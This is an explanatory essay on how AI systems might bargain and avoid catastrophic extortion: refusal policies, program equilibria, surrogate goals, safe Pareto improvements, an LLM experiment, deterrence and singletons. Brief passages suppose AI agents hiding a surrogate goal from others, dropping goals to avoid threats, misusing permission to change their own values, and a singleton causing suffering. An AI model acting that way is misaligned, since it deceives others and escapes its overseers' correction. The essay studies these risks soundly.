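DiGiovanni replies that this shows only that Alice would regret the commitment. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), he distinguishes a strategy that turns out best from one that looked best when the agent chose it. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob will pay, expects to gain $400, and so binds herself. She then learns that he pays only 30% of the time, so she should expect to lose $50. Bob's policy has made her threat a bad decision in hindsight, but there is still a 70% chance that she will press the button.

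Bob's refusal prevents the threat only if Alice chooses her policy in response to his. DiGiovanni asks why Bob should be confident that she will. Bob doesn't adapt his policy to hers, because adapting would let her exploit him. Alice may likewise commit to her threat without looking at her targets' policies, reasoning that many targets will give in to a threat made regardless of their policies.

Refusal could also succeed if nearly all capable agents independently adopted compatible policies. DiGiovanni doubts that they would. AI systems may have to bargain over large stakes before they are very good at it. Even systems that share a decision theory might model the situation differently or notice different evidence. The best way to bargain also depends on which agents a system expects to meet, so systems with different experience could reach different conclusions without reasoning badly.

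The difficulty remains even if both sides are updateless. Updatelessness would prevent commitments that an agent made only because it had overlooked a better option. But if Alice and Bob each deliberately ignore what the other has decided, they are again playing chicken, with both moving at once. Each has reason to stand firm if it expects the other to give way, and they may start with different expectations.

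DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because aggressive demands are risky and more kinds of agent will accept fair ones. He objects to how confidently others infer this from decision theory. The argument from rational choice is not enough to support refusal on its own, though other considerations could favour it, such as the ability of many potential targets to coordinate against threateners.

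### Threateners that resemble boulders

Someone in the path of a rolling boulder should move, because refusing to move won't make boulders any less likely to roll towards them. One critic of Samin's proposal asked whether this exception gives threateners a reason to make themselves look like boulders. An agent that could not model its target, or that had visibly given up the ability to reconsider, might get concessions that a more thoughtful threatener would not.

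Samin replied that the target should ask why the boulder is there. The target should step aside for a natural boulder but refuse to yield to one that someone created because they expected targets to yield. The same applies to a representative sent without authority to negotiate, since the sender still benefits from the concession and would stop sending such representatives if targets never conceded.

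This answer works if the target can tell where the danger came from. If it can't, it has to apply one policy to natural dangers and disguised threats alike. Always giving way rewards agents who disguise their threats, but refusing often enough to make disguise unprofitable means being hit by real boulders. AI systems could pose the same problem, because a rigid bargaining rule might be a deliberate attempt to extract concessions or an accident of training. Refusing to yield to an accidental rule deters nobody unless developers would otherwise start producing such rules on purpose.

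### Disagreement about threats and fairness

A refusal policy also needs a way to recognise threats. Its defenders agree that it doesn't apply to warnings, such as a bank's notice that it will repossess a house if the borrower stops paying. But they count an agent as a threatener if it has changed its own preferences to favour repossession in order to make its demands believable.

Taxes and criminal penalties are harder to classify, because a state punishes partly to influence people, which makes punishment look like a threat. Samin suggests that penalties meant only to deter wouldn't work on smarter agents. One reader objected that a state has reason to punish anyone who ignores its laws, so that others will obey. If two AI systems with refusal policies each regarded the other as the extortionist, neither would give in.

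Disagreement about fairness can cause failures even when both sides are honest. In the earlier example, system A thought that each side should get $50 of a $100 resource, while system B thought that B should get about $67. If B proposes the split it considers fair and A applies the rule for unfair offers, A accepts slightly less than 75% of the time. The rule keeps B from profiting by exaggerating what it considers fair, but about a quarter of these encounters still end in rejection. That might be tolerable in a trade that the parties can abandon, but it would be much worse if rejection led to a threat being carried out.

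Yudkowsky has also suggested a way for such agents to compromise. Each starts with the outcome it considers fair, then lists others that are progressively less fair to itself and slightly worse for the other side. For example, an agent might start with 100 for each side, then accept 98 for itself and 99 for its rival, then 96 and 98. The two lists should eventually overlap at an outcome that wastes something but is better than conflict. Because every concession gives the other side less than the fair outcome would, neither gains by pretending to have a more selfish idea of fairness.

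According to DiGiovanni, one side might decline to take part in such a procedure if it is confident that its rival will back down without one. It may worry that a rival who no longer feared the worst outcome would demand more. The rival could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if it had expected no procedure, which is hard to verify.

### Programs that read each other

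If refusal were the only rational policy, a threatener could count on it and these problems would matter less. Game theorists can test whether it is the only rational policy with program games, in which players submit programs that read each other, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that others can read. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes the resulting equilibrium as an ordinary equilibrium in the game of choosing programs, where neither player can do better by replacing its own program while the other's stays the same.

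Suppose Bob submits either a program that never pays or one that pays whenever refusing would cause the button to be pressed. Alice can choose among three programs. The table gives Alice's money first and Bob's second.

| Alice's program | Bob's program never pays | Bob's program pays if refusing would set off the button |
|---|---|---|
| Never presses | $10,000 / $10,000 | $10,000 / $10,000 |
| Presses unless paid, whatever Bob's program is | $9,500 / $0 | $11,000 / $9,000 |
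| Threatens only if Bob's program would pay | $10,000 / $10,000 | $11,000 / $9,000 |

The third program represents the threatener that defenders of refusal have in mind. It never does worse for Alice than the second program, and Bob's best response to it is the program that never pays. Bob then keeps his $10,000. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so this is an equilibrium in which no one makes a threat.

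But in another equilibrium, Alice submits the second program and Bob submits the one that pays, which leaves her with $11,000 and him with $9,000. Bob would lose everything if he switched to refusing, and Alice can't gain by switching. Each side wants to be the one whose program ignores the other's. Perfect transparency doesn't determine which of them succeeds, which is why Baumann found no clear winner between a threatener and a target that read each other's source code.

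Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind, known as a folk theorem. If a combination of payoffs is possible in the game and gives each player more than the worst the other can force on it, some pair of programs can sustain that combination as an equilibrium. Fortnow (2008) notes in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* that this is true even if the players meet only once. Alice can reduce Bob to nothing, while Bob can't push her below her original $10,000. If Bob could pay her any amount, the theorem would therefore allow equilibria in which he pays anything from a few dollars to nearly everything he has.

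*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2007), a draft by Kalai and co-authors of a paper that appeared in 2010, extends the result to other ways of making commitments. It concerns two-player games in which the players can coordinate through a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, and each is free to play without committing. With suitable commitment devices, the equilibria still include every achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. So being free not to commit does not by itself protect a target from extortion.

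These theorems show which outcomes could be stable, but they don't imply that all of them are equally likely. Many of the programs behind Tennenholtz's result are also fragile. The simplest cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so adding a harmless comment to one copy would end the cooperation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that run their opponent's program instead of comparing its text, and so respond in the same way to programs that behave alike. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each has a small chance at every step of acting without simulating. Cooper and colleagues report that the simplest programs of this type support far fewer equilibria than the folk theorem allows. A smaller set might favour refusal, but only if it excluded the equilibria in which the target gives in, and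 a general result about robustness doesn't show that it would.

Defenders of refusal could still argue that capable agents would settle on the equilibrium without threats, since most agents expect to lose from extortion on average. But if the agents settle on different equilibria, one may run the program that presses unless paid while the other runs the program that never pays. In the table, this pairing leaves Alice with $9,500 and Bob with nothing.

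## The view that threats can be redirected to harmless targets

When Alice has bound herself to press the button and Bob has bound himself never to pay, he loses $10,000 and she loses $500. A refusal policy may make this clash less likely, but it doesn't protect Bob's money once it happens. A surrogate goal is meant to provide that protection. It is a goal added to an agent to draw threats away from what its principal (the person or group it acts for) cares about, so that if a threat fails, the threatener attacks something that doesn't matter to the principal.

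Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a post on his website the following year.

### How a surrogate goal works

Suppose Bob leaves his dealings with Alice to an AI agent and gives it the new goal of preventing Alice from burning $500 of her own money. Bob doesn't care whether she burns it, but his agent treats this as exactly as bad as the loss of his $10,000, and Alice can verify this. She can now threaten to burn $500 unless the agent pays her $1,000. This puts as much pressure on the agent as the button would, and carrying out the threat would cost her the same. If the agent refuses, she burns her $500 and Bob keeps his $10,000.

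In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 targets yielded and 40 refused. The table shows what changes if all 100 use agents like Bob's and Alice makes the new threat each time.

| | Alice threatens to press the button | Alice threatens to burn $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in Alice's wealth | +$40,000 | +$40,000 |
| Change for the 60 who yield | −$60,000 | −$60,000 |
| Change for the 40 who refuse | −$400,000 | $0 |
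| Change in total wealth | −$420,000 | −$20,000 |

The expected destruction from each threat falls from $4,200 to $200. Alice makes the same demands, the same people yield, and she still gains $400 on average, so she has no reason to oppose the change. If she had originally threatened to create suffering, the 40 failed threats would now cause none.

The 60 who yield still lose $60,000. Baumann accepts that surrogate goals don't prevent such losses or stop a malicious agent from gaining power through extortion. He also describes a more ambitious version, in which the agent tries to prevent something that its principal would welcome, so that carrying out a threat against the agent would do good. He thinks this version would be especially brittle.

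### Choosing the surrogate

Baumann's example is an agent that wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Such spheres hardly ever exist, so the agent can pursue its other goals undisturbed until someone threatens to make one. An agent that hated the burning of money in general might waste effort stopping artists who burn banknotes in protest. An agent could instead care about its surrogate goal only when someone is making a threat, but it would then need a reliable way to tell threats from trade.

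A threatener might also combine the surrogate with the original target to make a bigger threat. Baumann suggests a surrogate without an upper limit, such as a dislike of platinum spheres that grows with their size, so that the threatener could threaten a larger sphere instead.

Getting the threatener's costs right is harder. If burning money cost Alice $800 and pressing the button cost her $500, she would gain only $280 on average from the surrogate threat and would return to the button. If burning cost her only $200, she would gain $520 and would also start threatening people who had been safe, such as those who pay only 30% of the time. Baumann therefore wants surrogates to be "threatener-neutral", making threats neither more nor less attractive. He worries that a threatener who lost out might punish the target for adopting the surrogate by attacking the original goal.

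A perfectly neutral surrogate leaves Alice indifferent between the two threats, so DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, suggests making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for the threatener. Bob's agent could respond to a threat to burn $490 as it would to a threat to spend $500 pressing the button. Alice would then gain $404 on average instead of $400, which compensates her a little for the risk that the agent won't respond as promised. Alternatively, the agent could yield less often to threats against the original goal, but then a threatener who didn't understand the surrogate would meet more refusals and press the button more often.

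Bob may not know what pressing the button would cost Alice. Suppose it would cost half of all threateners $300 and the other half $700, because they have different reputations to protect. A surrogate threat that costs $500 to carry out attracts only the $700 group. One that costs just under $300 attracts everyone, but it gives the $700 group about $160 more per threat than they gained before. Baumann lists such private information as a key obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* and models it in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019).

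Several targets with a shared interest face a further problem. If five people own the $10,000 together and each adopts a different surrogate, a threatener can still pressure all five at once by threatening the money. Baumann proposes that everyone choose surrogates by a common rule, so that people with similar goals get similar surrogates. He doesn't know how they would agree on the rule. Some would also have reason to break it, since an unusual surrogate might attract fewer threats.

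### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Whether an agreement qualifies depends on what would have happened without it, which rivals may disagree about. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), for cases where people let delegates bargain for them without knowing how the delegates will play.

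DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give a general definition. Let *p* be the agents' original strategies, *f*(*p*) the strategies after the change, and *U*ᵢ the payoff to agent *i*. The change *f* is a safe Pareto improvement if

*U*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*) for every agent *i* and every *p*,

and if at least one agent does strictly better for some *p*. A surrogate goal comes close to meeting this definition. Whether Bob's agent yields 60% of the time or 10%, Alice does as well as before, and Bob does better whenever a threat fails.

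In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, the delegates play a different game in place of the original. The new game has the same strategic structure, but each outcome is at least as good for everyone as the matching outcome in the original. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a game of chicken. The table gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

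| Choices | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each driver has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Before playing the new game, the drivers commit to what they will really do for each combination of tokens marked "dare" or "swerve". They then each reveal a token. If both reveal "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance that they crash and a 7 in 12 chance that they both swerve. For the other combinations, the second driver concedes completely, which he would normally never do. This would give him nothing and the first driver 8, but she has committed to transfer part of the 8 to him.

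In the original game, each driver might expect the other to swerve and so expect a payoff of 5. Neither would then agree to toss a coin over who swerves, because the coin toss is worth only 3 on average. But both can accept the new game without agreeing about what would have happened in the original.

This method assumes that delegates never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It also doesn't work in every game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if ordinary play in a two-player game could lead to two different outcomes that are already efficient (neither player could gain without the other losing), no safe improvement exists unless the players can pay each other. In their tests on randomly generated games, allowing these payments made safe improvements much more common and larger.

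### Simulated conflict and renegotiation

Two rivals could also agree to replace a real conflict with a simulated one. They would make the same demands as before, but if bargaining failed, they would accept the result of the simulation. In Fearon's $100 example, fighting is worth $30 to each side. A lottery at the same even odds would give each side $50 on average. The rivals would have to agree on the odds or on a simulation that both trusted, but not on a fair split. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent but notes important differences.

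Simulated conflict is a form of renegotiation. An agent that renegotiates first bargains as it otherwise would. If bargaining ends in conflict and the other side also renegotiates, the agent proposes a less destructive outcome and accepts it if the other side proposes the same one. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems, A and B, negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, both make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then proposes that they compete for control without the device. One of them may still lose badly, but both prefer this to certain destruction.

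### When each side would take part

Each side may hesitate to adopt a change that would benefit everyone if everyone adopted it. One side might worry that revealing a fallback will make the other bargain harder. The two sides might also propose different fallbacks, which would recreate the disagreement they were trying to escape. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study these worries using program games.

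In one example, two AI assistants are choosing a meeting time for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, no meeting happens and both principals get 0. Each assistant may have good reason to insist on its favourite if it thinks the other will probably give way. But they could agree to fall back on the third slot if they clash.

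An assistant that holds out for its favourite and ends up with the third slot gets 1, the same as if it had given way. So the fallback gives neither assistant a reason to hold out longer. Each can offer it without making its rival more aggressive, and both do better than they would with no meeting.

In the general result, each program specifies a set of acceptable fallbacks instead of a single one, and this set can depend on the other side's program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each player does at least as well in expectation by including fallbacks that give the other side no more than the greater of what it would otherwise have received and its worst payoff in any efficient outcome. If both players do this, neither ends up below its worst efficient payoff, which is roughly what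 it would get by conceding everything the other side wanted.

The result assumes that the two sides choose their programs independently and can read each other's exactly. Each player maximises its expected payoff given its own beliefs, which may be wrong, and allows more fallbacks when doing so doesn't lower that payoff. Each player must also be certain that a rival won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or respond to the extra fallbacks by withdrawing offers the player would have preferred. DiGiovanni and colleagues think a rival would have no reason to do either, because these fallbacks never leave the rival better off than full concession or what it would otherwise have received.

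The protection this gives depends on how bad full concession would be. If two systems can divide $100 in any way, the worst efficient outcome for each is to get nothing, so the guaranteed minimum is no better than the result of a clash that destroys the $100. The guarantee matters much more when failed bargaining would lead to something far worse than losing the resource, such as suffering on a vast scale. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players can't always count on anything better than this minimum.

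DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda lists several weaknesses in the proof. A rival might base its demands on a crude fact about its opponent, such as whether the opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder with those that do. The published program also offers its fallback unconditionally, so a rival risks little by renegotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni thinks a conditional offer would solve this problem but hasn't yet confirmed it formally. He reports that unpublished work suggests the main argument doesn't require both sides to commit at the same time.

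### An experiment with language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, April 2026) reported the first experiments on surrogate goals. The researchers tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. They used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and they filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent firm demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spend a sum on damaging his reputation or to burn the same sum.

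The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The model receives an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** The model undergoes further training on examples, so that it answers surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **Three-step scaffolding.** In separate conversations, the model checks for a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary threat and responds to the translation. When it decides whether to give in, it sees only the translation.
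- **Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator.** The steps are the same, but the model that translates has had extra training for the task.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 answers to estimate how often the model gave in. They measured the average squared difference between its answers to surrogate threats and its original answers to ordinary ones. A squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to about three percentage points. They also tested 1,216 situations in which someone might burn money without making a threat, since a good surrogate goal should not change the model's behaviour in those cases.

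| Method | Match with answers to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour where there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, without written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | Over 10% |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | 1–5%, depending on the model |

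Both versions of the scaffolding matched ordinary answers better than prompting did. Fine-tuning and scaffolding left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on general tests of ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, much worse on some of these tests, mostly because Claude refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues favour scaffolding because it had the fewest side effects.

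The models were already old when the results appeared. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the other models included a GPT-4 preview and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models might follow the instructions more accurately, but they might also refuse more often because they more readily detect that burning money doesn't hurt the user.

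The experiment tested only the target's side, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or whether to use it. The models' only options were to give in or refuse. In a real dispute, the restaurant owner might respond to damaging rumours with a publicity campaign, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Whether the threatener would believe it

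If Alice suspects the surrogate goal is a pretence, she will threaten the $10,000. Baumann points out that Bob is then no worse off than before, as long as his agent still responds to such threats as it usually does.

Once the agent has the new goal, it has a reason to hide that goal, since others can exploit it only if they know about it. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change before making it, or building in the goal from the start. Advanced systems might be able to verify each other's goals through simulation, but this is as uncertain as other ways for AI systems to inspect one another. DiGiovanni hopes that surrogate goals will be easier to verify than renegotiation, since a rival may need to check only that the agent has the goal and full authority to bargain, not what it would have demanded in other circumstances.

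An agent with a surrogate goal may not want to keep it. Yudkowsky considered a similar method in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* and rejected it for this reason. An agent that really cares about a surrogate goal, such as one about platinum spheres, has the same motive to protect it that its principal had to protect the original goal. The agent might adopt a second surrogate, or drop the first so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to keeping its goals, or also value keeping them. An updateless agent would not need to change its goals, because it could adopt a policy of treating threats against the surrogate as serious.

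### Whether cheap conflict would raise demands

People with insurance sometimes take more risks, and a target with a surrogate goal might do the same. Since failed threats no longer hurt Bob, he could tell his agent to refuse surrogate threats more often. Alice would then do better to threaten the $10,000 again. A rival that expects this will take part only if doing so won't lead the other side to bargain harder. DiGiovanni discusses two ways to make that condition precise:

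- **Participation independence** means that an agent demands what it would have demanded if its rival had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence** means that an agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that its rival would not take part.

Suppose A demands 60% of a resource whether or not B takes part, which satisfies participation independence. A may still have chosen 60% only because it expected B to take part, and would have demanded 50% if it had known that B would not. If B then stays out, A's higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. Foreknowledge independence rules out demands that depend in this way on whether A expects B to take part.

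In the 2024 model, participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are enough. DiGiovanni says the exact argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear, although some researchers consider this condition important. It would at least ensure that developers who prepare their AI for safe Pareto improvements don't make conflict with other systems more likely. Developers might satisfy it by giving an AI its surrogate goal first and letting it set its own demands afterwards. The AI would then care about the threats its demands provoked and have no reason to be reckless.

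### Commitments that come too early

The order of these steps may also determine whether surrogate goals remain possible. If an AI system has already locked in its demands, its rivals may suspect that it chose them because it expected conflict to do little harm. A developer could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war between AI systems left no humans alive, the AI could never get approval for a surrogate goal. The company could allow an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is available to consult.

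The exception would need careful wording, because an AI might misuse permission to change its own values. DiGiovanni thinks the risk would be minimal. He also admits that encouraging AI systems to be careful about commitments could backfire by delaying commitments that would make safe Pareto improvements possible.

### Whether a different policy would be better

Oesterheld has identified what he calls a gap in the justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements. They improve on a particular set of original strategies, but this doesn't show that agents should choose them over every other strategy. For example, if Bob's agent yields to Alice's threats 60% of the time, he loses an average of $600 per threat, even with a surrogate goal. If he could instead convince Alice beforehand that his agent would never pay, she would not threaten him and he would lose nothing.

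One reply is to look for improvements that work for any original strategy, as DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé tried to do. Bob could then choose whatever policy he thought best, including refusal, and add renegotiation to it. Oesterheld discusses another reply, in which Bob adopts the surrogate goal first and only then decides whether to refuse threats. Baumann favours the same order, because if threateners punished Bob for refusing, their punishment would already be aimed at the surrogate.

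Vojta Kovarik, a researcher who set out formal objections to surrogate goals in 2021, has asked for a list of scenarios in which safe Pareto improvements would help if most of the theory were complete. DiGiovanni agrees that concrete scenarios are important and plans a library of them in his agenda, but they concern ways in which AI systems or developers might lose the option of using these methods. Kovarik's request is harder to meet because it requires a plausible case in which rival systems can verify enough to redirect a threat but still can't avoid the conflict.

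### Whether AI systems would do this anyway

In an agenda for CLR, DiGiovanni writes that AIs capable of causing a catastrophe will "likely" use safe Pareto improvements by default, but that this is "arguably not overwhelmingly likely". Both sides benefit from less destructive conflict, so even a system with harmful goals would have reason to use them. But an early system or its developers might hastily make a commitment that rules them out, or might weaken a rival's reasons to take part. Even if the option remained, systems might not use it before a conflict broke out.

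CLR therefore plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and whether they understand the concept when someone explains it. It also wants to work out when agents would take part, and to persuade AI companies to keep the option open where this has little downside. DiGiovanni reports that the models his team has used are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about this, even with a lot of background material. He calls this an anecdotal impression and is unsure how well evidence from current systems will apply to future ones.

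## Deterrence, law and the alternative of a single dominant AI

Refusal policies and surrogate goals change how a target responds to a threat. Punishing the threatener can also make a threat unprofitable. Baumann suggests in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that retaliation, for example through criminal prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare among people. If AI systems in a multipolar world could punish one another for extortion, they might be able to deter it themselves.

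### Bob's counterthreat

Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to himself. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, the game is equivalent to one in which he has no button and hers does more damage to both of them. Pressing hers now costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500. Bob loses $11,000 instead of $10,000, which leaves him $1,000 in debt. For a demand of $1,000, the chance of success that Alice needs rises from one third to

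2,500 / (1,000 + 2,500) ≈ 71%.

In the earlier example, 60 of 100 targets yielded, so a counterthreat that was certain to be carried out would protect all of them. If Alice thinks a target that refuses might not retaliate, she counts only part of the extra $2,000.

| Chance that a refuser retaliates | Alice's average cost of carrying out a threat | Chance of success she needs | Her average gain if 60% yield |
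|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500 | 33% | $400 |
| 25% | $1,000 | 50% | $200 |
| 50% | $1,500 | 60% | $0 |
| 100% | $2,500 | 71% | −$400 |

Alice therefore loses money on average once refusers retaliate more than half of the time. But she has reason to doubt that they would. By the time she has pressed her button, Bob has lost everything, and pressing his own would cost him another $1,000 without recovering anything. So he has to commit beforehand, as she does. Baumann thinks that people find it psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, which would help AI systems only if they had similar dispositions. Bob's commitment also deters Alice only if she learns of it before she makes her own. Otherwise, carrying it out only adds $3,000 to the damage.

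When deterrence fails, retaliation makes the outcome worse. If 80 of the 100 targets yielded and the other 20 refused and retaliated, Alice would still gain an average of $300 per threat, so she would make all 100. The 20 clashes would destroy $270,000, compared with $210,000 if the targets had no buttons.

Bob could instead punish Alice for making a threat, whether or not she carried it out. She would then lose $2,000 each time she made one, so demanding $1,000 would be unprofitable even if he always paid. But he would have to recognise threats correctly, which is hard if he and Alice use different baselines. Baumann adds that others may be unable to tell preparations for a counterthreat from preparations for a threat, and that being willing to use counterthreats could escalate a dispute to an especially bad outcome for both sides.

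Retaliation also can't deter a threatener that has nothing to lose within the target's reach. Baumann therefore thinks it could be promising to keep all future agents vulnerable or risk-averse enough for retaliation to deter them. Better defences could make this impossible, because nobody can deter an actor that is safe behind them. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, strong defences may be a bigger concern where s-risks are at stake than the common worry that strong offensive weapons would make a first strike safe.

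Bob's defences might protect his money if Alice threatened it, but they would not help him if she threatened to create suffering inside her own territory. Her own defences would also protect her from his retaliation.

### Coalitions and shared values

A target too weak to deter a threatener alone might manage it with allies. Suppose ten people own $1,000 each. Alice can destroy any one person's money for $50, and she demands $100 from one of them. If nobody retaliates, she needs a one in three chance of success to break even, as in the first example. If all ten have promised to join in destroying $2,000 of her money, carrying out the threat costs her $2,050. She still stands to gain only $100, so she now needs a 95% chance.

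Without that promise, she can threaten them one at a time, and none of them can hurt her much. Baumann suggests that ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay, may work this way.

Allies have more reason to help a target if the threatened harm would hurt them too. Baumann expects extortionists to look for the most vulnerable target. A target's safety would then depend on how far its values overlap with those of powerful agents, not only on how many agents share its exact values. A system with unusual values would need allies that oppose extortion in general. Even these allies might not intervene if someone inflicted the same harm in retaliation, since they object to extortion and may not care about the harm itself.

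Most agents should want some protection against extortion, since they can expect to lose from it on average. Baumann notes that this may change once an agent becomes confident that it will make threats but never receive them. Even agents that want protection may leave it to others to provide, because it is a public good, which benefits agents whether or not they helped provide it.

Suppose a $200,000 alliance could stop all of Alice's threats in the example with 100 targets, and each dollar spent on it prevented an equal share of the harm. The targets would otherwise lose $460,000, so together they would be $260,000 better off. But if they split the bill equally, each person's $2,000 prevents only 1% of the losses and saves that person $46 on average, so each would rather let the others pay.

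They also have unequal stakes. The 60 who yield lose only $1,000 each, so paying $2,000 for protection would leave them worse off even if everyone paid. The 40 refusers lose $10,000 each, so they could pay the full cost themselves, at $5,000 each, and still be better off. Baumann expects the most vulnerable agents to contribute more for this reason. But one refuser's $5,000 prevents only a fortieth of the harm, which saves that refuser $250, so each refuser would also rather let the others pay.

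Conditional promises could solve this. If the alliance went ahead only once all 40 refusers had joined, none of them could get the protection without joining. Leskelä argues that AI systems could commit to cooperation more easily than to threats, which is some reason to expect that they could make such promises. But Baumann is unsure whether measures against extortion would be worth what the average agent would give up for them.

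### A law against threats

Agents that can't rely on volunteers to punish extortion might set up an authority to do it. The authority would first have to detect threats that both sides may want to hide, since a target that has given in may not want others to know. It would then have to work out who was responsible. A threatener could act through a delegate or an automatic device, and investigators might be unable to tell a deliberate design from an accident of training.

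The authority would also have to impose a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain. If it caught a quarter of threateners, and a successful threat brought in $1,000, the penalty would have to exceed $4,000 to deter a threat that was certain to succeed. If nobody could take that much from the strongest system, the law would deter only weaker systems.

In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä considers who might build a central arbitrator to check whether promises are sincere. AI companies or safety organisations could build it in advance, AI systems could build it together, or one system that others already trusted could build it for its own benefit. She expects systems with unusual preferences about social rules to accept an arbitrator more readily if it only verifies commitments and does not punish. But such an arbitrator could not stop a threatener that never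 asked for its services. She thinks the world would no longer be genuinely multipolar if an authority could punish every system. One reader asked whether even the arbitrator would amount to a singleton.

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would accept such a law or that it would last. They think superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, so mistrust need not be the main obstacle. They are more concerned about where the law would draw the line. Legal systems already forbid blackmail and threats of violence, and most recognise that people sometimes sign contracts under duress. But the threshold for blackmail is usually high. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that legal systems have not yet drawn the line to rule out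 value-destroying threats, and infer that drawing it objectively might be very difficult.

The problem is worse when the parties disagree about what is harmful. A law against anything that another party disvalues would forbid almost everything, because someone may object to any activity. A list of forbidden harms would be easier to apply, but a majority could leave out harms that matter only to a minority. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that a majority might ban things that a minority values highly but the majority does not.

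A ban would also hurt some of the parties who must agree to it. Alice expects to make $40,000 from her 100 threats. Her targets expect to lose $460,000, so they could pay her $40,000 to accept the ban and still save $420,000. But this would reward her for being able to threaten them, and give others a reason to acquire the same ability before signing.

The parties might agree more easily before they know which of them will be strong. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly suggest that people who don't yet know what they will value after reflection may be more willing to accept a widely endorsed way of making decisions. But a system that signed an early agreement while weak might still break it after becoming strong, unless the contract was iron-clad.

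### The case for a singleton

A singleton, or single dominant AI, would have no rivals, which removes the problem of restraining the strongest system. Within its reach, nobody else could carry out a large threat against its will, and it would not need to extort resources it already controlled. This would remove the incentive for rival powers to extort one another there, even if the theory of bargaining remained unsolved.

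Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argued that a superintelligence that established itself as a singleton could prevent almost any outcome, and might prevent suffering if its values led it to. They thought other routes to a singleton, such as a world government or a gradual convergence of everyone's values, were unlikely to succeed soon.

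Besides extortion, they discuss the danger that competition could force groups to give up some of their values to keep up with rivals. For example, if anxious or unhappy minds were more productive than happy ones, a group that refused to use them might fall behind. A singleton could forbid using such minds without worrying about competitors.

Brian Tomasik, in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), also thinks that humane values would probably need a singleton to survive such competition. But he adds that the singleton would have to keep its values stable and that its designers would have to care about humane values.

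### Suffering under a singleton

A singleton with other values could use the same power to cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that builds worker machines capable of pain because pain is an efficient way to control them. People evolved empathy partly because they had to live with one another, but a singleton would have no such strategic reason to care about its workers. It might be indifferent to suffering, or care only about humans and minds like theirs. Even a singleton that wanted to maximise happiness might use suffering workers if designing better ones would delay its expansion into space.

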